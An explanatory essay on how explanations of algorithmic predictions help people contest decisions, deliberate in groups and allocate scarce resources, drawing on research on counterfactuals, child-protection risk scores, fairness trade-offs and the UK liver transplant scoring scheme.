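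Someone seeking recourse takes the rule as given and wants to know how to satisfy it, so they need counterfactuals about things they can change, such as savings or work experience. Someone contesting a decision may want to show that the model used something it should not have, such as race, sex or age, which they mostly can't change. The same counterfactual is unlikely to serve both purposes. For example, a rejected applicant could truthfully be told that another year's experience would have got them an interview, and not learn that they would also have got one if they were white.

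The organisation may prefer to send only the first of those. Bauer and colleagues give the example of a bank that highlights a low income or short credit history and plays down counterfactuals that would reveal illegal discrimination. Huang and Grote argue that applicants should be able to rely on any counterfactual that changes the decision, even if the software has found one that requires a smaller change.

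It would be hard to supply every counterfactual that might matter. Huang and Grote point out that a model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man. The discrimination appears only when both change together. There are three combinations to test with two such characteristics and 31 with five, even if each has only one alternative value.

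Counterfactuals that show no sign of discrimination would not rule it out either. If a lender's model doesn't take race as an input, the software can't vary race to produce a counterfactual. The model may still treat people differently by race because it uses their postcode.

### Which errors can it reveal?

Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find wrong data. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has the wrong figure for her debts relative to her income. If the bank tells her the ratio she would have needed, she may realise that hers is already low enough. But it might instead tell her about some other change that would have worked, which wouldn't reveal the mistake. It would be simpler to show Aisha her record and ask whether it is correct. The FCA's results support this, since 92% of people spotted the wrong entry when shown a plain list of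 data.

When the data are right but the model's general pattern does not fit the person, a counterfactual can give them a starting point for a challenge. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, but would not have predicted this if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that in his case means he has too much iron, so he has good reason to think the prediction is wrong. To argue this, he needs to know quite a lot about iron, vegan diets and his own illness.

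Even a clearly relevant counterfactual may prove only part of a case. Employers used personality tests to screen out Kyle Behm, a US job applicant with bipolar disorder, and a lawsuit over his rejections challenged those tests. Behm needed to know that he would have got an interview with a better test result. As Huang and Grote explain, he also had to show that his illness had lowered the result and that the illness was not relevant to how well he could do the job. Reports from his previous jobs could help show that it was not relevant, but querying the model could not.

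Counterfactuals are weakest when the model is missing something important. The software can change only the model's inputs, so if Ana's trade isn't one of them, no counterfactual will include it. If applicants can choose what to change, it is easier to detect an input that the model has but does not use in their case. The applicant who earned £280,000 could ask what their predicted risk would have been with an income of £20,000. If the risk stayed exactly the same, that would suggest that the algorithm had not used their income. Another refusal would not show this by itself, because an algorithm that did use income would also refuse them at £20,000.

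### Letting the applicant ask the questions

Huang and Grote propose, roughly, that applicants choose their own changes and try a limited number of them on the model, with help from a case worker who knows the system and the relevant law. Behm could have tested both his personality result and his race without waiting for the employer to select an explanation. Ana, who could not check her attribution without access to the model, could enter a different date for her last job and see what happened to her score.

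The limit is meant to protect privacy and security, because someone who can ask unlimited questions may be able to reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information from it. Wealthier applicants might also find it easier to use what they learn to game the system. A case worker could help people use their few questions well, but would cost money. Huang and Grote leave open how much an organisation should have to spend.

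Their argument is philosophical, and they do not test whether people would find more errors this way. The FCA experiment gives some reason for caution, since people who learned more about an algorithm often became worse at questioning it. Choosing their own questions might keep applicants critical, but they might also ask just two questions, get consistent answers, and conclude that the model is right.

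Huang and Grote also mostly consider decisions that a model makes alone. When a caseworker makes the decision, Ana also needs to know how the caseworker used the model's score. The caseworker may have been right to ignore a wrong score, or may have misread a correct one.

### An explanation written for a challenge

To challenge a decision, a person needs to see the data used, what was left out, the rule, and a route to someone who can change the outcome. The office could write to Ana:

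> We are not offering you coaching at the moment. Our model estimates a 45% chance that you will still be out of work in a year, and we offer coaching above 50%. The model used three facts: you lost your job six months ago, you are 52 and you have a forklift licence. It did not account for your trade, your health or whether local employers are hiring. If a fact is wrong, or if something we left out matters, you can call Jonas Weber, who can change this decision.

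Ana can use the list of facts to correct her record. The list of omissions prompts her to mention that her trade has vanished, which she might otherwise assume the office already knows. The office can't list everything its model leaves out, so it should list the omissions that have most often led caseworkers to overrule the score.

The rule is the riskiest part of the letter, because seeing it made people in the FCA experiment less likely to challenge bad refusals. But leaving it out would make it hard for Ana to argue that the 50% threshold is too high, or to notice if the office had applied it wrongly. Putting the omissions right after the rule may remind her that a model can follow its rule and still be wrong. The office should test this guess by giving volunteers letters with deliberate errors and counting how many they catch, not just by asking whether they found the letter helpful.

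Jonas Weber needs the authority to overrule the model and enough time to look into what Ana tells him. If he first reads her score and a persuasive explanation of it, he may become more confident in the original decision without checking it any better, as the students with the visual puzzles did. He could instead read her reasons, decide what he would do, and then look at the score.

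## How do explanations help groups agree on what acting on a prediction would do?

Jonas Weber can change the decision about Ana, but not the rule behind it. Managers, caseworkers and residents may all want a say in that rule, but an explanation of Ana's score gives them little to discuss. Her six months without work add 0.20 to the score whether the office coaches the people with the highest scores, chooses people by lottery or closes the programme. To choose between those options, the group needs to know what effect each would have.

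Suresh and colleagues distinguish between understanding a model, knowing how to act on its output, and being able to justify that action. People who work together need all three. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms* (2020) reports that US child-welfare workers who use models every day stress that they must be able to explain the models to each other and to policymakers.

### What each rule would do

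Suppose the office serves two districts and can coach 100 people. It tests two rules on the scores of 1,000 jobseekers from another year before it offered coaching. One rule gives places to the 100 people with the highest scores. The other gives 50 places to each district, again starting with the highest scores. For each rule, the office counts how many of the people who stayed unemployed for a year would have had a place.

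| | North | South | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jobseekers | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Long-term unemployed without coaching | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| **Top 100 scores:** places | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Long-term unemployed reached | 12 (13%) | 38 (35%) | 50 (25%) |
| **50 places per district:** places | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Long-term unemployed reached | 20 (22%) | 28 (25%) | 48 (24%) |

A manager can point out that the top-100 rule reaches two more people. A resident of the North can object that it reaches only 13% of the people there who need help, compared with 35% in the South. A caseworker in the South can reply that an equal split would take 25 places from her district and miss ten more people there who need help. All three are right, and each can check the others' figures.

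Planners call this a *consequence table*. *Using Structured Decision Making to Evaluate Wetland Restoration Opportunities* describes a case study that used one and set rules for handling trade-offs. The approach aims to have participants discuss their assumptions and the modelling results openly. The office's table is simple enough for anyone to follow the trade-off. An equal split moves 25 places from the South to the North compared with the top-100 rule. Ten of the 25 people who lose a place would have stayed unemployed, as would eight of the 25 who gain one.

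The difference of two people in the totals is unreliable. Even if those rates were exactly right for future years, the equal split would by chance reach more people than the top-100 rule in roughly one year in four. The effect on each district is much more certain, because adding 25 places to the North's first 25 can't reduce the number of people reached there. A group that looked only at the totals could therefore focus its discussion on the least reliable difference in the table.

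"Reached" means someone who would have stayed unemployed got a place, not that coaching helped them. The office can add a row for the number helped only if it has measured what coaching does. The table may also become outdated once people start acting on the model. Participants in the 2020 workshop that Bhatt and colleagues ran discussed a model that predicts a high risk for a patient, mainly because of the patient's weight. If the patient loses weight but still has high blood pressure, and the model doesn't account for blood pressure, its new estimate will be too low. If doctors made weight loss a standard treatment, the model would become less accurate for many patients.

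### Do "risk", "case" and "error" mean the same to everyone?

People can agree on a sentence without agreeing on what it means. Herbert Clark, Susan Brennan and other conversation researchers use the term *common ground* for the knowledge and assumptions people share. As *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* explains, people build it by asking questions, correcting each other and showing they have understood, until they understand each other well enough for the task.

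The word "risk" is easily misunderstood. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied child-protection teams in Colorado who saw a score from 1 to 20 for each child. A score of 15 meant a 14% chance that the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years, though it may sound like a 75% risk of abuse. A score of 20 meant a 48% chance of placement. The teams knew that the scale was uneven, but they seem to have discussed only the score, not the probability.

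Even people who read a predicted risk correctly may want to know about a different risk. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a model helps staff decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes the model's score as the likelihood of adverse child-welfare outcomes in the months after a report. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023) cites research finding that this outcome did not match what staff were trying to judge. Staff relied more on their understanding of the family's situation than on the risk the model calculated from administrative data.

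The mismatch also occurs outside that county. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena and Sage, 2022) compared caseworkers' notes with scores from the risk assessment they used, which over 30 US states have adopted. In these initial findings, the scores did not match what the caseworkers had written about risk in the family. In Los Angeles, service providers used a questionnaire to score homeless people's "vulnerability" from 0 to 17. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) reports that researchers and people working in homeless services found that the questionnaire did not accurately capture vulnerability and that White clients tended to score higher. The housing authority now uses the score to decide who is eligible, not to rank people. People at a meeting could have agreed unanimously to house the most vulnerable first without noticing that the score did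 not accurately rank people by vulnerability.

The word "case" can be just as ambiguous. The Colorado trial covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports, and the software displayed the highest score in each household most prominently, so a "high-risk case" could mean a child or a whole family. In the employment office, someone who registers twice in a year could count as one case or two, which would change every percentage in the table.

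The word "error" may cause the most trouble because people use it for different failures. Under the top-100 rule, 50 places go to people who would have found work anyway, and 150 people who stay unemployed get no place. A manager worried about waste may count 50 errors, while a resident worried about neglect may count 150. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), a study of US public defenders, gives a similar example from face recognition. A jury could hear two error rates for the same software if one side counts a false positive whenever the wrong person appears anywhere in a list of possible matches and the other counts one only when the wrong person comes first.

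Specialists usually show both kinds of error in a *confusion matrix*, a grid that compares predictions with outcomes. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) describes a study by Shen and colleagues, who interviewed seven people and surveyed 102. People without technical training struggled with the terms and the layout, and they liked a flow chart best. The office's flow chart could start with 1,000 jobseekers, split them into 100 with a place and 900 without, and then split each group by who stayed unemployed. The office could test the chart by asking a few residents to find the 150 people the office missed.

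People who work on explainability did not agree on what the term meant. Bhatt and colleagues put participants into mixed groups of five or six and asked them to agree on a definition. One proposed definition was a summary of how a model works that lets people check whether the model serves its purpose. Another was a way for people and models to make better decisions together than either could alone. A policymaker called the technical community's definition "unsettling" because it focused only on exposing a model's inner workings.

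*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* reports an experiment in which 210 people read recorded conversations where a person told an AI system which puzzle piece to place. The system often repeated a vague description, such as "the pink piece", that fitted several pieces. Most participants couldn't see which piece it had chosen.

| What participants saw | Accepted right choices | Accepted wrong choices |
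| --- | --- | --- |
| The system's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, with doubt expressed about some wrong choices | 74% | 36% |
| The description, with doubt expressed when the system was unsure | 60% | 50% |

The precise description helped people notice misunderstandings without making them reject more right choices. The expressions of doubt in the third row helped further, but the researchers had used the correct answers to decide where to put them. When the researchers placed them using the system's own uncertainty instead, people accepted fewer right choices and caught fewer wrong ones than in the third row.

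The experiment involved one person judging one AI system, so it applies to a meeting only by analogy. But a similar misunderstanding can occur when a manager says "high-risk" and everyone nods. The manager could instead say, "The high-risk group is the 100 people with the highest scores. Half of them found work within a year without our help." Anyone who had a different group in mind could then object.

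### What happened in real groups

Public health officials in one study wanted something more like a consequence table than an explanation of a score. For *Static Algorithm, Evolving Epidemic*, Sivaraman, Kwak and colleagues (2025) showed a prototype to 11 officials from three county health departments in Pennsylvania. Its model used prescription records to estimate each patient's risk of dying from an overdose within six months. The prototype mapped the average risk by area and used SHAP values to show which inputs contributed most.

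The officials liked the maps but did not think they could act on a score alone. They needed a comparison or threshold they could explain to partners such as local government, police and hospitals. One suggested telling partners that a score had fallen from 12.2 to 11.8, to show improvement. Another wanted to compare neighbourhoods with the county, because the whole county's risk was already well above the state average.

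The SHAP charts caused confusion. One official saw the most important factor moving in what seemed to be a good direction and asked, "why isn't the risk score going down?" Sivaraman and colleagues explain that other factors can change at the same time and that the score is an average over many patients. For example, safer prescribing could cut an area's average risk from 12 to 10 deaths per 10,000 patients, but new patients with riskier prescriptions could push it back up to 12. The chart could then correctly show the prescribing factor improving while the score stayed the same. The official also wanted to know what the department would have to do to change the score, which an attribution can't show.

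A larger problem, which the officials pointed out from local knowledge, was that overdoses increasingly involved illegal drugs and that people who never see a doctor do not appear in prescription records. A department that sent help wherever the map showed high risk could therefore miss some of the people in most danger. The employment office's table similarly leaves out unemployed people who have never registered.

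These findings come entirely from group interviews of 30 to 45 minutes. The researchers could not record the sessions and worked from notes, and the officials did not use the prototype to make real decisions. The study gives good reasons to add comparisons to a risk score, but it does not show that officials would then make better decisions.

Evidence from Cyprus supports using concrete examples, though it is also informal. Kamilaris, Padubidri and colleagues (2025), in *GAEA*, describe three years of running an online model of the island's environment that estimates risks such as landslides, floods and wildfires. Banks and insurers could not understand the usual measures of the model's performance, but they did understand statements such as "We predicted 90% of historic landslide events during the last 10 years."

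That example is easy to understand but leaves out the false alarms. If the model's high-risk zones contained 90% of past landslides and covered 5% of the island, they would be very informative. If they covered 85% of the island, they would be little better than zones drawn at random, so an insurer needs both percentages. Kamilaris and colleagues also recommend statements such as "The wildfire at location X occurred due to factors Y and Z", based on how the model's output responds to its inputs. Such an analysis shows what affects the model's estimate, but it doesn't show what caused the fire.

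Public authorities in Cyprus asked more directly about consequences. For example, they asked for sites for firefighting equipment from which crews could reach every location in the highest risk class within five to ten minutes. To choose those sites, the authorities need travel times and a way to compare possible sites, as well as a risk map. All of this is the builders' own account of what their users said, and they did not test how well anyone understood the examples.

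### A trial with child-protection teams

Grimon and Mills provide much stronger evidence that a group can make good use of a prediction. In their randomised trial, teams of about five workers met each weekday to decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. The teams could see the 1-to-20 score for randomly chosen families. One worker read out the report, someone else (usually the supervisor) looked up the score, and the team talked until everyone agreed.

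The teams knew what the model predicted and what kinds of data it used, and their training included examples of when not to follow it, but they got no explanation of why a particular child's score was high or low. The model summarised the family's past records and did not use the new report. A child with no history could therefore have a low score even if the new report clearly alleged sexual abuse, which the law required the teams to investigate. At the end of the trial, supervisors correctly recalled that the score summarised history and did not cover every aspect of future risk.

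Children whose teams could see the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injuries, although that result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children, which was significant (p = 0.046). The teams did not investigate more families overall or investigate high-scoring children more often. They seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores.

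Grimon and Mills suggest that the workers considered what an investigation would achieve as well as how much danger a child was in. For example, 30% of the children with the highest score had already had an investigation in the previous year, so another might have added little. The teams' notes offer some evidence that their discussions changed when the score was available. The notes were 4.3 percentage points more likely to contain words about timing, such as "new" or "prior", and 4.1 points more likely to mention siblings or custody, though the second difference was not quite statistically significant. These results fit the idea that a summary of the past left more time to discuss what had changed, though word counts can't show how well the workers understood each other.

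The trial did not test whether explaining each score would have helped. It also can't show how much the group discussion contributed, because no one made the decisions alone. Larger teams seemed to reduce some disparities between groups of children more than smaller teams did, but Grimon and Mills did not assign team sizes at random.

### Who gets to use the explanation

Families did not sit on those teams, and many never learned that anyone had reported them. The people a model affects are often absent when others discuss it. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) describes workshops on fairness at the lending organisation Kiva with nine employees from five departments. Some of them knew a lot about borrowers' concerns, but no borrower took part. An employee may know that borrowers want lower fees but not which of two unfair rules they would find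 easier to accept.

People who work with a model can also be denied an explanation of it. In *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (2023), workers in homeless services reported what they believed were harmful errors in a model that scored people for housing. The organisation deliberately did not tell them how it calculated the scores, so they developed their own theories about when the model went wrong. They said they often felt powerless to act. Some of the errors they reported may have been correct scores, but without an explanation they had no way to find out.

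Giving everyone the same information does not give everyone the same power to use it. Participants in a workshop run by Bhatt and colleagues imagined a model that explains why it rejects applications to rent a flat. They expected brokers and well-informed applicants to use the explanations to improve their next application, while disadvantaged applicants kept getting rejected. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020), which examines how San Francisco assigns children to schools, argues that collecting people's preferences works better when they have fairly equal power and resources. It recommends public discussion in a common language, with information on how changes to the system might affect outcomes. In the employment office, a jobseeker may hesitate to contradict the manager who controls her coaching place, even if the table is clear.

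People may also distrust whoever prepared the information. *Finding Places* (2018) describes how residents and experts in Hamburg used a shared data platform, which did not involve AI predictions, to look for places to house refugees. Some participants feared that someone had manipulated the data to steer their suggestions, so the organisers had to explain where the data came from and how they had ruled sites in or out. The discussions were mostly calm, but some people called the process "faked" participation meant to restore peace in the city. *Finding Places* attributes most of the disapproving comments to vague or incorrect information. Organisers can correct a mistake about a site by providing better information, but that doesn't address the complaint that the important decisions have already been made.

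### Agreeing on facts and disagreeing on values

A group can succeed without reaching a consensus. Tuomisto, Pohjola and Rintala (2020), in *From insight network to open policy practice*, describe the aim as *shared understanding*, in which people know what facts, opinions and values the others hold, where they disagree, and why. Nobody has to change their mind, but everyone should be able to explain the other positions correctly. Their test asks participants whether the written record includes:

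- all the important information
- everyone's important value judgements, not only those of the decision-maker
- the decision-maker's criteria
- the reasoning that led from those criteria to the decision

The employment office could pass that test with a short note: "We all accept that the top-100 rule would have reached 50 people and the equal split 48. The managers prefer the top-100 rule because it reaches more people. Residents of the North prefer the equal split because the top-100 rule would give their district a quarter of the places, although it has 45% of the long-term unemployed. The director chose the equal split because she thinks a fairer balance between districts is worth reaching two fewer people." A manager could accept every figure in the note and still think the director was wrong. More data might change the estimated difference of two people, but it would not show how much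 a fairer balance is worth.

Values also affect which facts people see. *Using decision analysis to support implementation planning in research and practice* notes that decision analysis does not prescribe which consequences to examine or how to value them. The office's table counts everyone out of work for a year equally, whether they find a job in month 13 or never work again. It compares districts but not age groups, and it has no row for people who care for a sick parent. If the managers choose the rows on their own, residents will be arguing about facts the managers thought were important.

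## Why does explaining a prediction not settle who gets a scarce resource?

Ana and another jobseeker, Carla, both want the employment office's last coaching place. Ana's estimated risk of still being out of work in a year is 0.45, and Carla's is 0.30. Even if both scores are calibrated and both attributions match the model exactly, the caseworker doesn't know how much coaching would help each of them, or whether the place should go to the person at higher risk or the one who would benefit more.

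### Risk is not benefit

Suppose coaching would cut Ana's risk of long-term unemployment from 0.45 to 0.40 and Carla's from 0.30 to 0.15. It would then prevent 5 cases among 100 people like Ana and 15 among 100 people like Carla. Giving the last place to Carla would do three times as much good, even though Ana's risk is higher and nothing is wrong with her score or its explanation.

The office needs to know the *treatment effect*, which is the difference an intervention makes to a person's outcome. Perdomo (2024), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, writes it as

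w = y(1) − y(0)

where y(1) is the person's outcome with the intervention and y(0) is the outcome without it. If y is 1 for someone who finds work within the year and 0 for anyone else, the average w is 0.05 for people like Ana and 0.15 for people like Carla. Ana's attribution only divides up her risk without coaching, so it contains no information about y(1).

Adding coaching to the model's inputs would not solve the problem. Suppose that last year caseworkers coached the people who seemed to be struggling most. Of the 100 people they coached, 40 stayed unemployed, compared with 160 of the other 900 (18%). A model trained on these records could learn to associate coaching with higher risk. An accurate attribution would then show that coaching had raised a person's risk score, even if coaching had helped everyone who received it.

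In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues describe a model that predicted a lower risk of complications for pneumonia patients who had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent patients with asthma to intensive care, where they received better treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed intensive care would have withdrawn the treatment that lowered these patients' risk.

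The most reliable way to measure the effect of coaching is an experiment. The office could take 400 people with records like Carla's and coach a random half of them. If 60 of the 200 people without coaching stayed unemployed and 30 of the 200 with coaching did, the estimated effect would be 0.15, with a 95% interval from about 0.07 to 0.23. In a trial of the same size with people like Ana, 90 without coaching and 80 with it might stay unemployed, an estimated effect of 0.05 with an interval from about −0.05 to 0.15. Even with 800 people enrolled, the office could not be confident that coaching helps people like Carla more than people like Ana, because the interval for the difference between the two effects would include zero.

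Without an experiment, the office must assume, for example, that its records include everything that influenced both who got coaching and who found work. Perdomo warns that predicting how treatment effects differ between people is difficult and requires strong assumptions about the model and how the data arose. If caseworkers chose people partly for their enthusiasm and didn't record it, no attribution will reveal that.

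### Twenty-five candidates for ten places

A foundation offers ten scholarships to the candidates with the highest test scores. After the first round, the lowest winning score is 70. The foundation tells each of the other fifteen candidates that a score just above 70 would have won, advises them to reach at least 70, and lets them retake the test before the awards are final. All fifteen reach 70. Now 25 candidates have scores of at least 70 for ten scholarships, so the foundation must refuse at least fifteen of them.

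The advice was reasonable for each candidate as long as the other candidates' scores didn't change. But the cut-off depends on those scores, so it rises when they rise, even though the scoring method stays the same.

Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi (2025), in *Your Recourse, My Loss?*, study this problem when several organisations each have a limited number of places. They calculate the smallest change that would get person i accepted by organisation j, call its cost c_ij, and convert it into a welfare value:

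w_ij = e^(−γ c_ij)

The value is 1 if no effort is needed and approaches 0 as effort grows, at a rate set by the constant γ. *Individual welfare* is the total value if everyone could go to the organisation that is easiest for them. *Social welfare* is the highest total value possible with the places that exist, and the difference between the two is the *welfare gap*.

Suppose three jobseekers want to retrain. A place at College A is worth 0.9 to each of them, and a place at College B is worth 0.5. Individual welfare, the total if each could attend their preferred college, is 3 × 0.9 = 2.7. But College A has one place and College B has two, so the best possible total is 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.9, about 70% of individual welfare. If all three follow their individual advice and prepare only for College A, two will get no place while College B's two places stay empty. Moving College B's places to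 College A would raise the best possible total to 2.7.

Khotanlou and colleagues tested this with two real datasets, one on credit and one, COMPAS, from US criminal justice. For each, they trained 15 models to act as lenders and took 200 people whom all 15 refused. They provided 200 places in total but spread them unevenly.

| | Credit | COMPAS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best matching with the original places | 84.1% | 83.2% |
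| Places moved freely between lenders | 100% | 100% |
| Places moved, with a penalty for each change | 94.8% | 93.1% |

The percentages are shares of individual welfare. Even when there was a place for everyone, about a sixth of the ideal welfare could not be achieved because the places were with the wrong lenders. In a further test on COMPAS, the researchers gave extra weight to people who faced the hardest changes. This doubled the lowest welfare value among people who got a place, from about 0.06 to 0.12, but reduced total welfare by 3.4%.

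The exact percentages mean little outside the experiment, because they change with γ and the costs measure distances between records, not the money or months of work a real person would need. The model also assumes a central planner who can assign people to lenders and move places between them. A school district might come close to having one, but competing banks don't. When there are fewer places than people, as with the scholarships, some people will be refused however the places are arranged.

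The foundation could still give its candidates more honest advice: "The lowest winning score was 70. Other candidates can also improve, so reaching 70 may not be enough next time."

### Need, benefit, equality and desert

Even if the office knew every treatment effect and the number of places, it would still have to choose a rule. Ana has the greater need, since she would be at higher risk with coaching (0.40) than Carla would be without it (0.30). Carla would benefit more. A lottery would give them an equal chance. Someone might also think Carla deserves the place because she has come to every appointment. All four positions are compatible with the same scores and explanations.

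Equality between groups raises a further problem when a model has better information about one group than another. In *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) calculate how much different fairness rules can then reduce the number of places that go to people who really have the outcome the model is meant to predict.

Suppose the office has 100 places for 500 jobseekers with long records and 500 newcomers. In each group, 100 people will stay unemployed without help. The model identifies 100 people with long records who each have a risk of 0.80. It cannot distinguish between the newcomers, so it scores them all at 0.20.

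| Rule | Places for people with long records | Places for newcomers | Long-term unemployed reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest scores first | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Equal places for each group | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Equal opportunity | 20 | 80 | 32 |

*Equal opportunity* requires that people who would stay unemployed have the same chance of a place in both groups. Here, 16 out of 100 such people get a place in each group. The newcomers need 80 places for this because most of their places go to people who would have found work anyway. *Max-min fairness*, which makes the result for the worse-off group as good as possible, gives the same answer when both groups have the same overall rate of unemployment.

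Bachmat and Livni Navon define the *price of fairness* as the best total without the fairness rule divided by the best total with it. For equal opportunity in this example, the price is 80 / 32 = 2.5. They prove that the price has no upper limit. Suppose there are 100 places and two groups of 10,000 people, and 100 people in each group will stay unemployed. The model identifies all 100 in the first group but has no useful information about the second. Giving the places to the people with the highest scores would reach 100 people who will stay unemployed. Equal opportunity would give about 99 places to the second group and reach only about two such people in total. The price would be even higher if long-term unemployment were rarer.

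They then look for rules that limit how far the total falls below the best possible. For two groups of equal size, *proportional fairness* maximises the product of the groups' results instead of the sum. It would give each group 50 places in both examples, reaching 50 people instead of 80 in the first and about 50 instead of 100 in the second. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that with two equal groups and a calibrated model, this rule always achieves at least half of the best possible total.

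Switching from the proportionally fair split to any other cannot raise one group's result by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's. A group cannot lose more than 100% of its result, so the other cannot gain more than 100%, and the total cannot more than double.

Bachmat and Livni Navon also propose *achievable equal opportunity*, which counts only the people the office could have reached in each group by giving that group every place. In the first example, that is 80 people with long records and 20 newcomers. Giving each group 50 places reaches half of each, 40 and 10. With m groups, this rule always achieves at least 1/m of the best possible total.

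These results show what might be lost under a rule, which is useful to know before choosing one. But calling that loss a "price" implies that the highest total is the right starting point and that fairness is an optional extra. A newcomer could reply that everyone who needs help is entitled to the same chance of getting it, so the highest-scores rule is the one that takes something away. The calculation, like the office's table of districts, also counts people reached, not people helped. If coaching worked much better for newcomers, the rule with the lowest total in the table could do the most good.

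### Who gets the next liver?

The UK has had this argument over donated livers. In 2018 it replaced regional allocation with a national scheme for adults. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists two aims: more years of life from donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. When a suitable liver becomes available, a formula gives each patient a Transplant Benefit Score, and the highest scorer gets the first offer. According to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, the formula uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor.

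The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explains that the NHS considered three goals. *Need* puts the sickest patients first. *Utility* favours those who would live longest after a transplant. *Benefit* favours those whose lives it would extend the most. The Trust tells patients that the goals can't all be given equal weight because "they would each pick a different person". Three invented patients illustrate this, with figures in years.

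| Patient | Life without a transplant | Life with a transplant | Time gained | Time gained in the first five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joan, 64 | 0.3 | 8 | 7.7 | 4.7 |
| Priya, 33 | 1 | 15 | 14 | 4 |
| Liam, 29 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 1 |

Allocating by need would give the liver to Joan, allocating by utility would give it to Liam, and allocating by benefit would give it to Priya. The NHS chose to allocate by benefit. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that simulations had compared all three approaches with the old system, and that the benefit model reduced deaths on the waiting list and gave the population the most years of life.

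However, the formula counts survival only over the first five years. As the last column shows, this puts Joan first, although Priya would gain almost twice as much time. Narayanan and colleagues explain that about 85% of patients live at least five years after a transplant, so the formula gives most groups a similar figure for survival with one. The differences between patients therefore come mostly from how long they would live without one, which means the formula mostly measures need, even though the NHS chose it to measure benefit.

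Modelling based on 1,808 patients assessed at Scotland's liver transplant unit shows how much this affected younger people. The figures are medians, in days.

| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two age groups were equally ill by the UK's standard measure of liver disease. Yet some older patients could score high enough that an offer was likely before they were ill enough to qualify for a transplant, while many younger patients would have had to become urgently ill to score that high.

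The scheme also has a serious defence. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years and that survival after transplants did not worsen. Mortality also became more equal across age groups. If older patients do die sooner while waiting, someone who puts need first could reasonably support giving them priority. But biases in the waiting-list data may have distorted the predictions. Narayanan and colleagues also suspect that part of the improvement came from sharing livers nationally, which would have helped very ill patients in regions that had been short of livers.

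The formula gives little or no weight to some ideas of fairness. For most patients, time spent waiting doesn't count, because research found that counting it does not serve any of the three goals. That is a good reason only for someone who accepts those goals, and many people think a queue is fair in itself. The formula also doesn't consider what patients deserve. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist whom Narayanan and colleagues quote from the *Financial Times*, said that patients found the treatment of younger people particularly unfair. Younger patients were often born with liver disease or developed it as children, while older ones had more often developed it through choices such as drinking.

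### What explaining the score achieved

A patient group identified the problem in 2015, three years before the scheme began. It told the NHS that capping survival at five years "diminishes the benefits for younger patients", because they would keep benefiting long after that. The group could work this out from knowing what the formula predicted, without an explanation of anyone's score. The NHS kept the cap, apparently because five years of follow-up data were readily available and longer follow-up was not.

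Narayanan and colleagues note that public information about the scheme focused much more on the list of inputs. A feature attribution also covers the inputs. An attribution for a 31-year-old patient could have shown correctly that her age lowered her score, but not that a ten-year or twenty-year horizon might have reversed the effect. To see that, she would have needed to know which outcome the formula predicts and the alternatives to it.

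Sarah Meredith was that age when she discovered by accident that the score existed. She had several genetic conditions, including cystic fibrosis. When she asked the NHS to explain the score, staff repeatedly told her she would not understand it. She eventually found a web app that calculates it, which the surgeon and data scientist Ewen Harrison and his team had built. She used the app to see how the formula treated younger patients. But neither her doctors nor an appeals process could override the result, so understanding the score gave her no way to change it.

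Examining the formula's output also showed that, with everything else equal, it predicted that patients with cancer would live longer without a transplant than patients who did not have cancer. For the first three years, excluding a suspension during the pandemic, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) argue that transparent algorithms let patients and clinicians understand the basis for a decision.

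However, transparent formulas were not enough on their own. The scheme used readable statistical models, but it had one set for patients with cancer and another for everyone else. Each set could look sensible by itself even if comparisons between them did not make sense. Narayanan and colleagues note that the mistake was revealed only by testing simulated patients. Someone checking one patient's attribution would probably have missed it.

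People disagree about how to interpret the cancer result. A comment under the essay by Narayanan and colleagues cites a published reply to it. The reply argues that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That could justify a lower priority for some of them, but it would not explain why adding cancer to a patient's record should increase their predicted survival without a transplant.

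NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022. In May 2023 it also stopped counting whether patients without cancer were in hospital. Changing the goal took longer. During an official review of the scheme, PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) asked for an independent expert check of the calculation, a clear public account of it, and a review of the weight given to age. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease often diagnosed in people in their twenties or thirties.

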